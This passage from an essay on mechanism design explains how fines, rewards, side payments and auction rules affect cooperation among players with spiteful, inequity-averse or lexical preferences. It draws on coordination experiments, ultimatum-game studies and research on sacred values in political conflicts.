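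Other methods change what the players expect and leave the payoffs alone. Weber started with small groups that had learned to coordinate, then gradually added members who were told the group's history. High effort could survive this expansion. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross used a stag hunt in which two players got 1,000 each if both took the risky action, and a player who took the safe action got 800 whatever the other did. Coordination failure was widespread when the players could not communicate, remained significant when one of them could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

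Messages may work less well in the rewarded Prisoner's Dilemma. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured that a promise to cooperate is credible only if someone who intends to defect would gain nothing by making it. In the game with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, a player who takes the safe action gets 800 whatever the other does, so they have no reason to lie. With the reward of 1.5, a defector gets 4 if the other player cooperates and 1 otherwise. Players therefore want the other to cooperate whether or not they plan to cooperate themselves, which makes their promises less credible. Clark, Kay and Sefton found support for the conjecture when they compared games of these two kinds, though people in other experiments have acted on such promises.

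Players can also reveal their expectations by paying to take part. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned places in a related game where pay depended on the group's median effort. The game's worst equilibrium yields 70 cents, so a person who pays $1.20 for a place presumably expects a better one, and the other players can infer this from the price. Devetag and Ortmann report that the auction completely overcame the coordination failure.

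The clearest evidence that players do not always follow risk dominance comes from Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. Their subjects played 75 stag hunts in a row, with the payoff of the safe action changing at random between games. In the games where playing safe was risk-dominant, subjects cooperated 65 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent in the last ten. A designer can use risk dominance to judge how confident players must be that others will cooperate, but players may gain that confidence from experience or conversation.

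Devetag and Ortmann extend their conclusion to life outside the laboratory, where people can usually talk, watch each other and meet again. This is plausible for a small group of acquaintances, but less so for a large group of strangers who must all cooperate. Devetag and Ortmann themselves note in their survey that hardly anyone has calibrated these experiments to real situations.

Artificial agents that learn by trial and error have a similar problem. Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation an equilibrium without payments, if each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. In the running example, a player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round instead of a steady 3, so it does at least as well by cooperating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. Conitzer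 and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs that could read each other's code. They argue that developers need to coordinate their agents on one good equilibrium. Otherwise each agent may aim for an equilibrium that suits it slightly better, and their combined actions may be neither good nor an equilibrium.

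### Coalitions that break away

When two players can sign a binding contract, neither has to guess what the other will do. But with three or more players, some may sign a contract that leaves out the rest.

Suppose three players can share 1 unit of money, and any two can take all of it without the third, as in a majority vote. If they agree on a third each, players 1 and 2 can do better by leaving together and taking half each. Player 3 can then offer player 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4, which gives both more than they had. Player 1 can then outbid player 3, and the bidding can continue indefinitely because, under any division, some pair can get more by leaving together.

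The core of such a game is the set of divisions that no coalition has a reason to abandon. A division is in the core if every coalition's members together receive at least as much as they could secure by themselves. If the players' shares are s₁, s₂ and s₃, this requires

s₁ + s₂ ≥ 1, s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1 and s₂ + s₃ ≥ 1.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) ≥ 3, which means the shares would have to total at least 1.5. The players have only 1 to share, so the core is empty.

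An outside party could supply the difference. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) define the cost of stability as the smallest payment, made only if all the players stay together, that gives the game a non-empty core. Here the cost is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Each player can then receive 0.5. No pair has a reason to leave, because any two players would have 1 between them either way.

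Unlike the promises to lone cooperators, this subsidy must be paid every time it works. A designer with the power to fine could avoid paying it. If a pair that broke away were fined a third of a unit, it would keep only two thirds, and an equal division among all three would be stable without a subsidy.

Changing the voting rule can also save money. If n players have equal votes and at least q must agree, the cost of stability is n/q − 1. Requiring unanimity reduces it to zero, because no smaller coalition can secure anything. For 101 players who decide by simple majority, it is 101/51 − 1, or about 0.98, almost as much as the sum they are dividing. The designer could also give one player a veto, which makes the core non-empty, but the only stable division gives that player the whole sum. If player 1 had to be part of every winning pair, for instance, any share for player 3 would leave players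 1 and 2 with less than the 1 unit they could take together.

In other games, stability can cost far more than cooperation produces. Bachrach and colleagues consider games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging, so it is efficient for everyone to work together. In such games with n players, the cost of stability is at most √n − 1 times what the whole group produces, and for large groups some games come close to this limit. For 100 players, the limit is nine times the group's output.

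These calculations assume transferable utility, meaning that a coalition's value is a single quantity its members can divide however they like. Money works this way if each member wants only a larger share for itself. Attitudes to risk do not matter here because nothing in the calculations is uncertain. But the conditions for the core involve only amounts, so they cannot represent a member who would refuse a particular partner at any price.

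### Side payments between the players

Players can also try to secure cooperation through promises to each other, rather than relying on an outside party. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, examine games in which players can make binding offers to pay one another, depending on what everyone does, before they choose their actions. They find that the outcome is not always efficient, even when players have complete information and contracts cost nothing to write.

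In the running example, such offers can work. Suppose each player promises that, if it alone defects, it will pay the other 2. A lone defector then gets 4 − 2 = 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is now dominant, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates and 2 rather than 1 if the other player defects. The promises have the same effect on a lone defector as the designer's fine, but the money goes to the victim.

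Now raise the payoff of a lone defector from 4 to 5. The players need larger promises, so let each promise to pay 2.5. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then get 2.5 each, and cooperating is again dominant. But player 1 can do better by promising only 1.5:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

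Player 2 still does best to cooperate whatever player 1 does, because it gets 3 rather than 2.5 if player 1 cooperates and 1.5 rather than 1 if player 1 defects. Knowing this, player 1 defects and gets 3.5 instead of 3. Player 1 has in effect paid player 2 to tolerate its defection, and the players' total payoff falls from 6 to 5.

No other pair of promises would secure mutual cooperation in this game. Whatever player 2 promises, player 1 can restore the original payoffs by promising to return every payment it receives, and can also promise to pay player 2 an extra 1.5 if player 1 alone defects. Defecting is then dominant for player 1, and player 2's best reply is to cooperate, which brings 1.5 instead of 1. Player 1 can therefore always get 3.5, and player 2 can do so in the same way. They would need at least 7 between them for neither to want to change its promise, but mutual cooperation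 yields only 6.

The manoeuvre is profitable only if the player's greed exceeds its partner's fear, in Clifton's sense of those terms. Greed is what the player gains by defecting while its partner cooperates. Fear is what the partner would save by defecting too, so the player has to pay the partner at least that much to keep it cooperating. In the running example greed and fear are both 1, so the player makes no profit, but in the modified game greed is 2 and fear is 1, so it can.

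Like the calculations about promises from outside, this one assumes only that each player wants more money for itself and that a payment is subtracted from one player's total and added to the other's. The order of the offers can also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when two players take turns making offers, rather than making them simultaneously, this leaves more efficient equilibria of a certain type intact.

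The difficulty arises because each player can bind itself without the other's consent. If the two could instead sign a single contract that required both to cooperate and took effect only if both signed, player 1 could not substitute a smaller promise of its own. It could only sign, for a payoff of 3, or play without a contract, for a payoff of 1.

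## Preferences about what other players get

People will turn down free money when they think somebody else is getting too much. The standard demonstration is the ultimatum game, which Güth and colleagues ran in 1982. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; if not, both get nothing. (Weibull's choice between an equal split and 90 percent is a reduced version.) A responder who cared only about their own payoff would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

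Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The rejection rate would be higher if proposers made more low offers. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) tabulates experiments in which about 70 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Most responders reject offers of 20 percent or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

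Refusing 20 percent of $10 costs only $2, so perhaps people would accept low offers if more money were at stake. In Indonesia, Cameron had subjects divide 200,000 rupiahs, about three months' income for them, and most proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, note that responders in the earlier experiments hardly changed their behaviour as the stakes rose. But proposers in those experiments made few low offers, so responders had little to reject. Andersen and colleagues designed an experiment in northeast India to produce many low offers, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). Rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose.

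Proposers' offers depend less on the stakes than responders' decisions do. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies of the two games and found almost no effect of stake size on ultimatum offers, although the proposers in northeast India did offer smaller shares of larger sums. The responders' behaviour is encouraging for a designer because a large enough material gain outweighed the dislike of unequal shares for nearly all of them.

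### Why people reject low offers

A proposer may offer 40 percent out of fairness or out of fear that the responder will reject a smaller offer. The dictator game separates these motives by removing the responder's power to reject. Larney and colleagues cite an analysis by Engel in which dictators gave 28 percent on average and 36 percent gave nothing. Fear of rejection therefore explains part of the typical ultimatum offer but not all of it.

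Fear cannot explain why responders in the ultimatum game reject low offers, since they move last. They may dislike unequal results, or they may be reciprocating, which means repaying kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from retaliation in repeated games, because reciprocators respond to a hostile act even when they have nothing to gain later. Binmore suspects that beginners cooperate out of habit, but habit explains the rejections less well, because behavior in this game changes little with practice.

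Behavior in an ordinary ultimatum game cannot distinguish these explanations, but they predict different responses to a redesign in which a lottery, rather than the proposer, chooses the 20 percent share. A responder who dislikes inequality would have the same reason as before to reject it, whereas a reciprocator would have nobody to punish.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for a dislike of unequal results is the most widely used. For two players, the utility of player i is

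Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The α term applies when the player has less than the other player, and the β term when it has more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. With β at 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

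A responder who accepts a share p of one dollar, where p is below one half, gets a utility of p − α(1 − 2p). Rejecting brings zero, so the responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). That threshold is 20 percent if α is 1/3 and 30 percent if α is 3/4. Because the formula is linear, the threshold is the same share of any sum, so the formula cannot explain why rejections disappear at high stakes. Fehr and Schmidt chose the linear form for simplicity and acknowledge that it may not be fully realistic.

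Inequity aversion can help a designer. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the other gets nothing, so the defector's utility is 4 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives 3, so a player with β above 1/4 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator even without a fine. But the same player's fear of cooperating with a defector may be harder to remove. With the fine of 2, a player who cooperates against a defector gets 0 while the other gets 2, so the cooperator's utility is −2α. If both defect, each gets −1. A player with α above 1/2 therefore prefers to defect against a defector, and the fine no longer makes cooperating dominant. If both players are like this, the fined game has two equilibria again.

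Whether such preferences affect behaviour also depends on the rules. Roth and colleagues ran a market version of the ultimatum game in four countries, in which nine proposers made offers and one responder accepted or rejected the highest. Within five or six rounds, competition had pushed up the winning offer until the responder got practically everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this very unequal split is the only equilibrium outcome, however much the players dislike inequality. No proposer can make the split equal by offering less, because another will win with a higher offer, so each may as well try to win.

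The result would change if the winning proposer could withdraw its offer after the responder had accepted it, leaving everyone with nothing. A proposer who hated getting less than the responder might then withdraw, so the responder would have reason to prefer a more equal offer to the highest one. The players have the same preferences in both markets, but the option to withdraw lets one player act on them without the others.

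### Spite in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Fehr and Schmidt leave out people who enjoy being ahead, for whom β would be negative. They believe such people exist but find that these people have almost no influence on the outcome of the experiments they study. A designer who wants cooperation has less reason to leave such people out.

We can model spite as

U = own x − s × other's x,

where s measures how much the player minds the other's gains. An own-payoff maximizer has an s of 0, and the player from earlier who subtracts the other's payoff from its own has an s of 1. An inequity-averse player who is behind also behaves like this, with s equal to α/(1 + α), but once it is ahead it no longer wants the other to have less.

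Suppose the designer fines each defector f. If the other player cooperates, the spiteful player gets 3 − 3s from cooperating and 4 − f from defecting, and so prefers to cooperate if

f > 1 + 3s.

If the other player defects, cooperating gives the player −s(4 − f) and defecting gives it (1 − f)(1 − s), so it cooperates under the same condition, f > 1 + 3s. The 1 is what the player gains by defecting, before the fine, and the 3s is the value it places on reducing the other player's payoff by 3. A fine of 2 works only if s is below 1/3, but for any s there is a fine large enough to work.

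A reward for joint cooperation is much less effective. If each player gets r when both cooperate, the player's utility from mutual cooperation is (3 + r)(1 − s), and defecting alone still brings 4. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if

(3 + r)(1 − s) ≥ 4.

At s = 0.5, r must be at least 5, compared with 1 for a player who cares only about their own payoff. When s is 1 or more, no reward is large enough, because the designer gives the same reward to the other player, whom this player wants to do badly.

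The designer could also make a lone defector pay damages to the player who cooperated, as in the side payments between players. Damages of d cost the defector d and give the other player d, and a spiteful defector dislikes both effects. Cooperating is dominant if d is above (1 + 3s)/(1 + s).

| s | Fine must exceed | Damages must exceed | Joint reward must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
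| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 1.86 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.95 | 37 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | No reward works |
| 2 | 7 | 2.33 | No reward works |

For these players, the form of an incentive can matter more than its size. Damages of 2.5 are enough to make a player with an s of 2 cooperate, but a joint reward of a million would encourage the same player to defect. The damages never have to exceed 3, however large s is.

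If the designer pays each cooperator a reward b whatever the other player does, cooperating is dominant when b is above 1 + 3s, the same threshold as for the fine. The problem with the joint reward is that a player can deprive the other of it by defecting, even if the defector would have earned the same reward by cooperating.

Spite also makes it harder to escape the joint reward's other equilibrium, mutual defection. At s = 0.5, cooperating alone gives the player −2 and mutual defection gives it 0.5. With a reward of 10, the player will therefore cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. For a player who maximizes only its own payoff, the threshold is 10%.

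None of these methods makes a very spiteful player want to take part. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation changes its utility from 1 − s to 3(1 − s). Its utility rises if s is below 1, but at s = 2 it falls from −1 to −3, because the player gains 2 and counts the other player's gain of 2 as a loss of 4. If refusing to join leaves both players defecting, this player will refuse, and the designer can secure its cooperation only by compulsion.

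### Spiteful bidding

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that cares only about its own payoff can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins. The auction is therefore a common example of a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

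Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and the other at 7. If both bid honestly, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. But if the second bids 9.99 instead, it still loses and pays nothing, while the winner pays the seller 2.99 more and gains only 0.01.

If the loser does not know the other's bid, it risks winning and paying more than 7. The more spiteful it is, the more risk it will accept. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) uses a weighted difference between a bidder's own gain and its rivals' gains, which is the spite model on a different scale. Suppose a bidder with an s of 0.5 values the item at 7 and thinks its only rival will bid honestly, with every amount from 0 to 10 equally likely. At its best bid z, the loss from narrowly winning, z − 7, equals the value it places on making the rival pay more, 0.5(10 − z), so z = 8. If the rival values the item at 7.5, the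 spiteful bidder wins and pays 7.5, which is more than the item is worth to it, and the rival, who values the item more, does not get it.

In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a loser cannot raise the winner's payment in this way. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012) cites Brandt and colleagues' finding that second-price auctions bring in more revenue than first-price ones when bidders are partly but not wholly spiteful. A seller may therefore have little reason to discourage spite, even if it hurts the bidders.

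*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) collects cases from radio spectrum auctions. In Israel's 5G auction of 2020, the Cellcom group paid 30 percent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior set of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". The company challenged the auction in court and lost. In Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34 percent more than Swisscom, also for an inferior set.

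These cases are suggestive at best. The complaint came from the company that did badly, and a telecoms company may want to drain a competitor's funds to gain customers and profit later, rather than to cause harm for its own sake. The auction's designer faces the same difficulty either way, since the company will bid to raise its rival's price. Laboratory evidence is more direct. Aradhye and colleagues cite experiments by Cooper and Fang and by Kimbrough and Reiss in which subjects tended to overbid when they thought an opponent valued the item much more than they did, which is when overbidding carries the least risk of winning.

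### Auctions that leave no room for spite

In the weighted model, a bidder will accept a loss to inflict a larger one on another bidder. Aradhye and colleagues doubt that shareholders would tolerate this, so they study a milder, lexicographic spite, in which bidders harm others only when choosing between options that give them the same payoff. A player like this would still cooperate in the fined Prisoner's Dilemma, because with any fine above 1 it gets less by defecting. In an auction, however, every losing bid gives the loser a payoff of zero, so even this mild spite can determine which losing bid it makes.

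They define a spite-free equilibrium as a combination of bids where no bidder can raise its own payoff by changing only its own bid. It must also be impossible for a bidder to change its bid in a way that lowers somebody else's payoff, keeps its own the same and raises nobody's. They then ask which mechanisms for selling one item make honest bidding a spite-free equilibrium for all possible bidder values and never leave an honest bidder worse off for taking part.

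Threshold mechanisms are the only ones in which a bidder cannot change another bidder's gain without a loss to itself. The seller fixes an order of bidders and a price for each, then offers them the item in turn, and the first to accept gets it. For example, the seller might offer the item for 8, first to a bidder who values it at 7 and then to one who values it at 10. The first declines and the second buys, gaining 2. The first bidder could prevent this only by buying the item at a loss of 1, and it cannot change the second bidder's price.

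Two impossibility results follow. If the mechanism must treat all bidders alike, it cannot put them in an order, and the only mechanism left is one that never allocates the item. The same is true if the mechanism must be efficient, meaning that no loser has bid more than the winner. A mechanism that never sells meets this condition only because it never has a winner, while any fixed price that a bidder might accept can violate it. For example, if the seller had offered the item to the first bidder for 6, that bidder would have bought it even though the second valued it more.

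The proof that only a threshold mechanism works starts with the price the winner pays, which must be the lowest bid that would still have won against the others' bids. If the price were higher, an honest bidder whose value lay between the lowest winning bid and the price would win at a loss, and if it were lower, a bidder whose value lay between the two would gain by overstating that value.

Next, Aradhye and colleagues show that this price cannot depend on the other bids. Suppose there are two bidders, and the first wins and pays 4 if the second reports one value but wins and pays 6 if the second reports another. If the second bidder's true value is the one that leads to a price of 4, it can report the other value instead. It still gets nothing, and the winner pays 2 more. With more bidders the argument is harder, because one changed bid may pass the item from one rival to another, so that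 one bidder gains while another loses. Aradhye and colleagues therefore change the bids one at a time and count the bidders whose payoffs change. They show that at some step a bidder can hurt another without lowering its own payoff.

Each bidder therefore has a fixed price. The bidder who wins when everyone is willing to pay their price comes first in the order, the one who wins when everyone except that bidder is willing comes second, and so on. The count uses a harsher kind of spite, in which a bidder will hurt one rival even if another benefits, but a final step shows that mechanisms immune to the milder kind are also immune to this one.

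The result covers the sale of a single item to bidders who know what it is worth to them and whose bids are single numbers. It also makes the demanding requirement that honesty be best for every combination of values, as though each bidder could see the others' bids. A bidder that puts its own payoff first and thinks its rival might bid any amount would still bid honestly in an ordinary second-price auction, because every overbid carries some risk of a loss. The theorem matters most where bidders can harm others without that risk. Aradhye and colleagues give the example of combinatorial clock auctions, which end with a supplementary round of bids after the open rounds. If the open rounds have allocated everything, a bidder can be sure of keeping the licences it has won, and its further bids only raise what others pay.

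Using only threshold mechanisms need not reduce the seller's revenue much. If two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best prices are 0.625 for the first bidder and 0.5 for the second, and the expected revenue is 0.39. The best a seller can do with own-payoff maximizers is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5, which would raise 0.42 on average. The loss approaches zero as the number of such bidders grows, because somebody will almost certainly pay a price close to 1. But the seller has to put some bidders ahead of others for reasons unrelated to their bids, which a public authority may find hard to defend.

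Selling several items gives bidders new ways to act on spite. A bidder may be indifferent between two licences at the prices offered and choose the one the next bidder wants. Aradhye and colleagues show that offering the items one after another at fixed prices is safe if they are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. They have no complete answer for other cases.

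### Removing one player's influence on another's payoff

A threshold mechanism is safe because a loser cannot change the winner's payoff without lowering its own. The same idea can help with other social motives. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (2016, final version 2017), Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues look for mechanisms that work without the designer knowing whether the players are selfish, altruistic, envious or vengeful.

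Bierbrauer and colleagues assume only that a player choosing between two actions that give everyone else the same payoff will not choose the one that gives it less. This holds for players motivated by inequity aversion, altruism, reciprocity or spite, because these motives affect a choice only when it changes what somebody else gets. They call a mechanism externality-free if the payoff of a player who reports honestly does not depend on what the other player reports. If honest reporting also gives each player its highest payoff under such a mechanism, it is an equilibrium for all players who satisfy the assumption, because a lie could not raise the liar's payoff or change what an honest partner receives.

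In the Prisoner's Dilemma, damages of 3 have this effect:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator gets 3 and a defector gets 1, whatever the other player does. Defecting neither hurts the other player nor helps an envious player catch up, so spiteful and envious players both do better to cooperate. This is why the damages in the earlier table never had to exceed 3. The designer needs to know how much harm a defection causes, but not the value of s.

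Bierbrauer and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer's valuation and the seller's cost were each either high or low. Both players knew both values, but the mechanism had to rely on their reports to set the quantity and the payments. In one treatment, the experimenters used the mechanism that would earn the seller most if everyone were selfish. It gave a high-value buyer almost no reason to be honest. When the seller's cost was low, understating the valuation reduced the buyer's payoff only from 3.99 to 3.97, but reduced the seller's much higher payoff from 6.65 to 5.52.

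Of 63 buyers, 8 understated their value when the seller's cost was low and 10 when it was high. In another treatment, which used an externality-free mechanism, only 1 and 2 of 64 buyers did. With a low-cost seller, lying cost the buyer two cents under both mechanisms, but under the externality-free one (where the buyer got 3.41 instead of 3.43) the seller got 5.33 either way. A larger penalty therefore can't explain why almost no buyers gave up the two cents once doing so no longer hurt the seller. With a high-cost seller, the externality-free mechanism also raised the cost of lying from 2 cents to 19, so the fall there has two possible causes.

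The externality-free mechanism gave better control over behaviour but did not raise the seller's profit, which averaged 4.77, compared with 4.82 under the other mechanism. The difference was not statistically significant. Protecting players from each other restricts the quantities and prices the designer can choose. In this game, more than a third of high-value buyers would have had to lie before the externality-free mechanism became the more profitable one.

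The experimenters then tried a compromise. Since only buyers had been lying, they removed the buyer's influence on the seller's payoff but kept the seller's influence on the buyer's payoff. The seller received more than the buyer paid when the buyer reported a low valuation, and less when the buyer reported a high one. Fewer buyers lied than under the original mechanism, and average profit was 4.90, higher than under either of the other mechanisms. The designer had to be able to cover the difference in each sale and expect to break even on average. The designer also had to know which lies to prevent, and learned that from the first treatment.

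In a second application, full protection raised average welfare. Two people, one with high earning ability and one with low, reported their abilities to a tax authority. A scheme by the economist Thomas Piketty makes each person's tax depend on both reports, which would achieve the best possible redistribution if both people were selfish. By understating their own ability, a high-ability person could lower the other's payoff from 3.98 to 2.32 at a cost of 0.02 to themselves, and 21 of 126 did. Under the fully protected scheme, in which each person's tax depended only on their own report, 4 of 126 did. Average welfare was 6.93 under this scheme and 6.78 under Piketty's, although Piketty's would have done better if everyone had been selfish. The proportion of liars under Piketty's scheme was close to that in the first trading treatment, but here 5 percent would have been enough for protection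 to raise average welfare.

In Bierbrauer and colleagues' experiment, subjects could lie only about a number that determined the payoffs. The paper's assumption would not cover a player who acts arbitrarily or one who objects to the action itself. For example, someone who thinks cooperating is wrong may defect even when this lowers their own payoff by 2 and leaves the other player's unchanged.

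## Preferences that no payment offsets

Suppose a player in the running example objects to the act of cooperating, perhaps because it has promised a third party that it will defect or thinks cooperating is dishonourable. It then values defecting at b on top of its material payoff, and the fine must exceed 1 + b to make cooperating dominant. Damages of 3 are enough for a player with any degree of spite, but they leave a cooperator only 2 better off materially than a defector, so they fail here if b is above 2. The joint reward works better than it did against spite, because this player will cooperate with a cooperator when 3 + r is above 4 + b, and for any b, some r is large enough.

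A large enough payment would offset this player's preference, though the designer may not know the amount or be able to afford it. This is because every unit of money is equally valuable in the sum x + w, and b is finite. If either assumption is false, there may be no payment large enough.

### When more money stops mattering

Most people value an extra unit of money less the more they already have, and for some, more money may eventually add almost nothing. Let R be the largest difference that money can make to a player's utility, from the worst penalty the designer could impose for defecting to the best reward the designer could give for cooperating. If refusing to cooperate is worth more than R to the player, no payment or fine will make the player cooperate.

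Suppose a player starts with nothing and values m units of money at 10m/(m + 10). The first 10 units are worth 5, the first 90 are worth 9, and no amount is worth as much as 10. If the designer pays m for cooperating and nothing for defecting, and refusing is worth v, the payment has to exceed 10v/(10 − v):

| Value of refusing | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 40 |
| 9 | 90 |
| 9.9 | 990 |
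| 10 or more | No payment works |

A designer who has seen a player turn down 90 cannot tell whether 1,000 would succeed or whether nothing would.

Fines are also limited by what the designer can collect. If b is 5 and the designer can take at most 4 from the player, the player does better by defecting and paying the fine.

A player that would not agree to cooperate for any payment will still accept some risk of having to cooperate if the payment is large enough. Suppose refusing is worth 12 to the player in the table, and the designer offers a contract in which a coin toss decides whether it must cooperate. The expected loss is 6, so the player will sign for any payment above 15. For enough money, it would accept any risk below 10/12, or about 83 percent. Similarly, a doctor who would not perform a certain operation for any salary might take a well-paid job with some chance of having to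 perform it.

### Preferences that always come first

A player with a lexical preference against an act will not accept any amount of money to make that act even slightly more likely. It compares options first by how likely they are to involve the act, and considers money only to break ties.

Such a player violates an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. If a player likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, continuity requires some probability p at which the player is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, this means that however bad an outcome is, a player would accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest gain.

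In the running example, let A be cooperating for nothing, B refusing with a payoff of 3, and C refusing with a payoff of 4. With b = 5, a player's utilities for these are 0, 8 and 9. The player is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when 9(1 − p) = 8, so p is 1/9. In general, p is 1/(4 + b), which is 1/99 when b is 95 and 1/999 when b is 995. The acceptable risk shrinks as the objection grows but never reaches zero. No value of p makes a lexical player indifferent. If p is zero, the gamble is C, which is better than B, and if p is above zero, the gamble is worse than B.

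John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a player chooses among gambles as though maximizing the expected value of a single utility number if, and only if, its preferences satisfy continuity and three other axioms. A lexical player violates continuity, so it has no such number. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* describes theories that weaken the continuity axiom to cover these players. Roughly, each option gets a list of numbers, and the second numbers count only when the first are equal. The player with a bounded value for money satisfies continuity, so turning down every possible payment does not prove that a preference is lexical.

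Philosophers disagree about whether a lexical preference can be reasonable. Many people who say they would not accept any risk of death for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though a car might kill them on the way. Someone with a lexical preference for survival would have to leave the bill where it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel nonetheless defend a lexical theory as a way of stating the precautionary principle, the idea that policy should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible.

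In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson considers someone who wants as much as possible of a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income. He argues that, given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, this person cannot accept continuity in easy cases and reject it for catastrophes. The argument has less force against a player who objects to an act, since an act need not come in degrees as income does.

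### Sacred values

Psychologists call a value sacred, or protected, when people refuse on principle to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded with outrage to "taboo trade-offs", which put a price on such a value, and tried to reaffirm their commitment to it ("moral cleansing").

Most early experiments gave invented scenarios to North American students. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports responses from people with a stake in a real dispute: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they ruled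 out a compromise however much their people would gain from it. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

Each person then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, which the researchers assigned at random. In one experiment, the settlers' versions were:

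| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With money | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

The extra benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. The same thing happened when the deal offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash, so the mention of money cannot be the whole explanation.

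The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the settlers' odds of strongly supporting violence by three quarters, and roughly halved the students' odds of intense anger and disgust and the refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. The settlers' responses changed even though the concession made no practical difference to their deal, which already kept the refugees out of Israel. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

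None of the preferences described so far predicts the anger at a better offer. Extra money should please a player with a price, and at least slightly please one who places a bounded value on money. A lexical player should ignore it or use it only to break ties. The absolutists may have had lexical preferences, but they must also have cared about the offer itself, as players do when a payment weakens their other motives to cooperate.

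The experiment also tells us more about what would prevent agreement than about what would secure it. Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, but an absolutist who is less angry may still refuse to sign. A designer who controls only material payoffs also cannot supply a symbolic concession, because it has to come from the other side. For example, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, told an interviewer in 2006 that Israel should apologize for what happened in 1948, and that the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return.

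Several of the same researchers later studied Iran's nuclear programme. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians online about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused. For the 14 percent who said Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits, both additions lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. These results held after adjusting for how misleading people thought the deal was. The threat of sanctions, which works like a fine, backfired about as much as the payment did.

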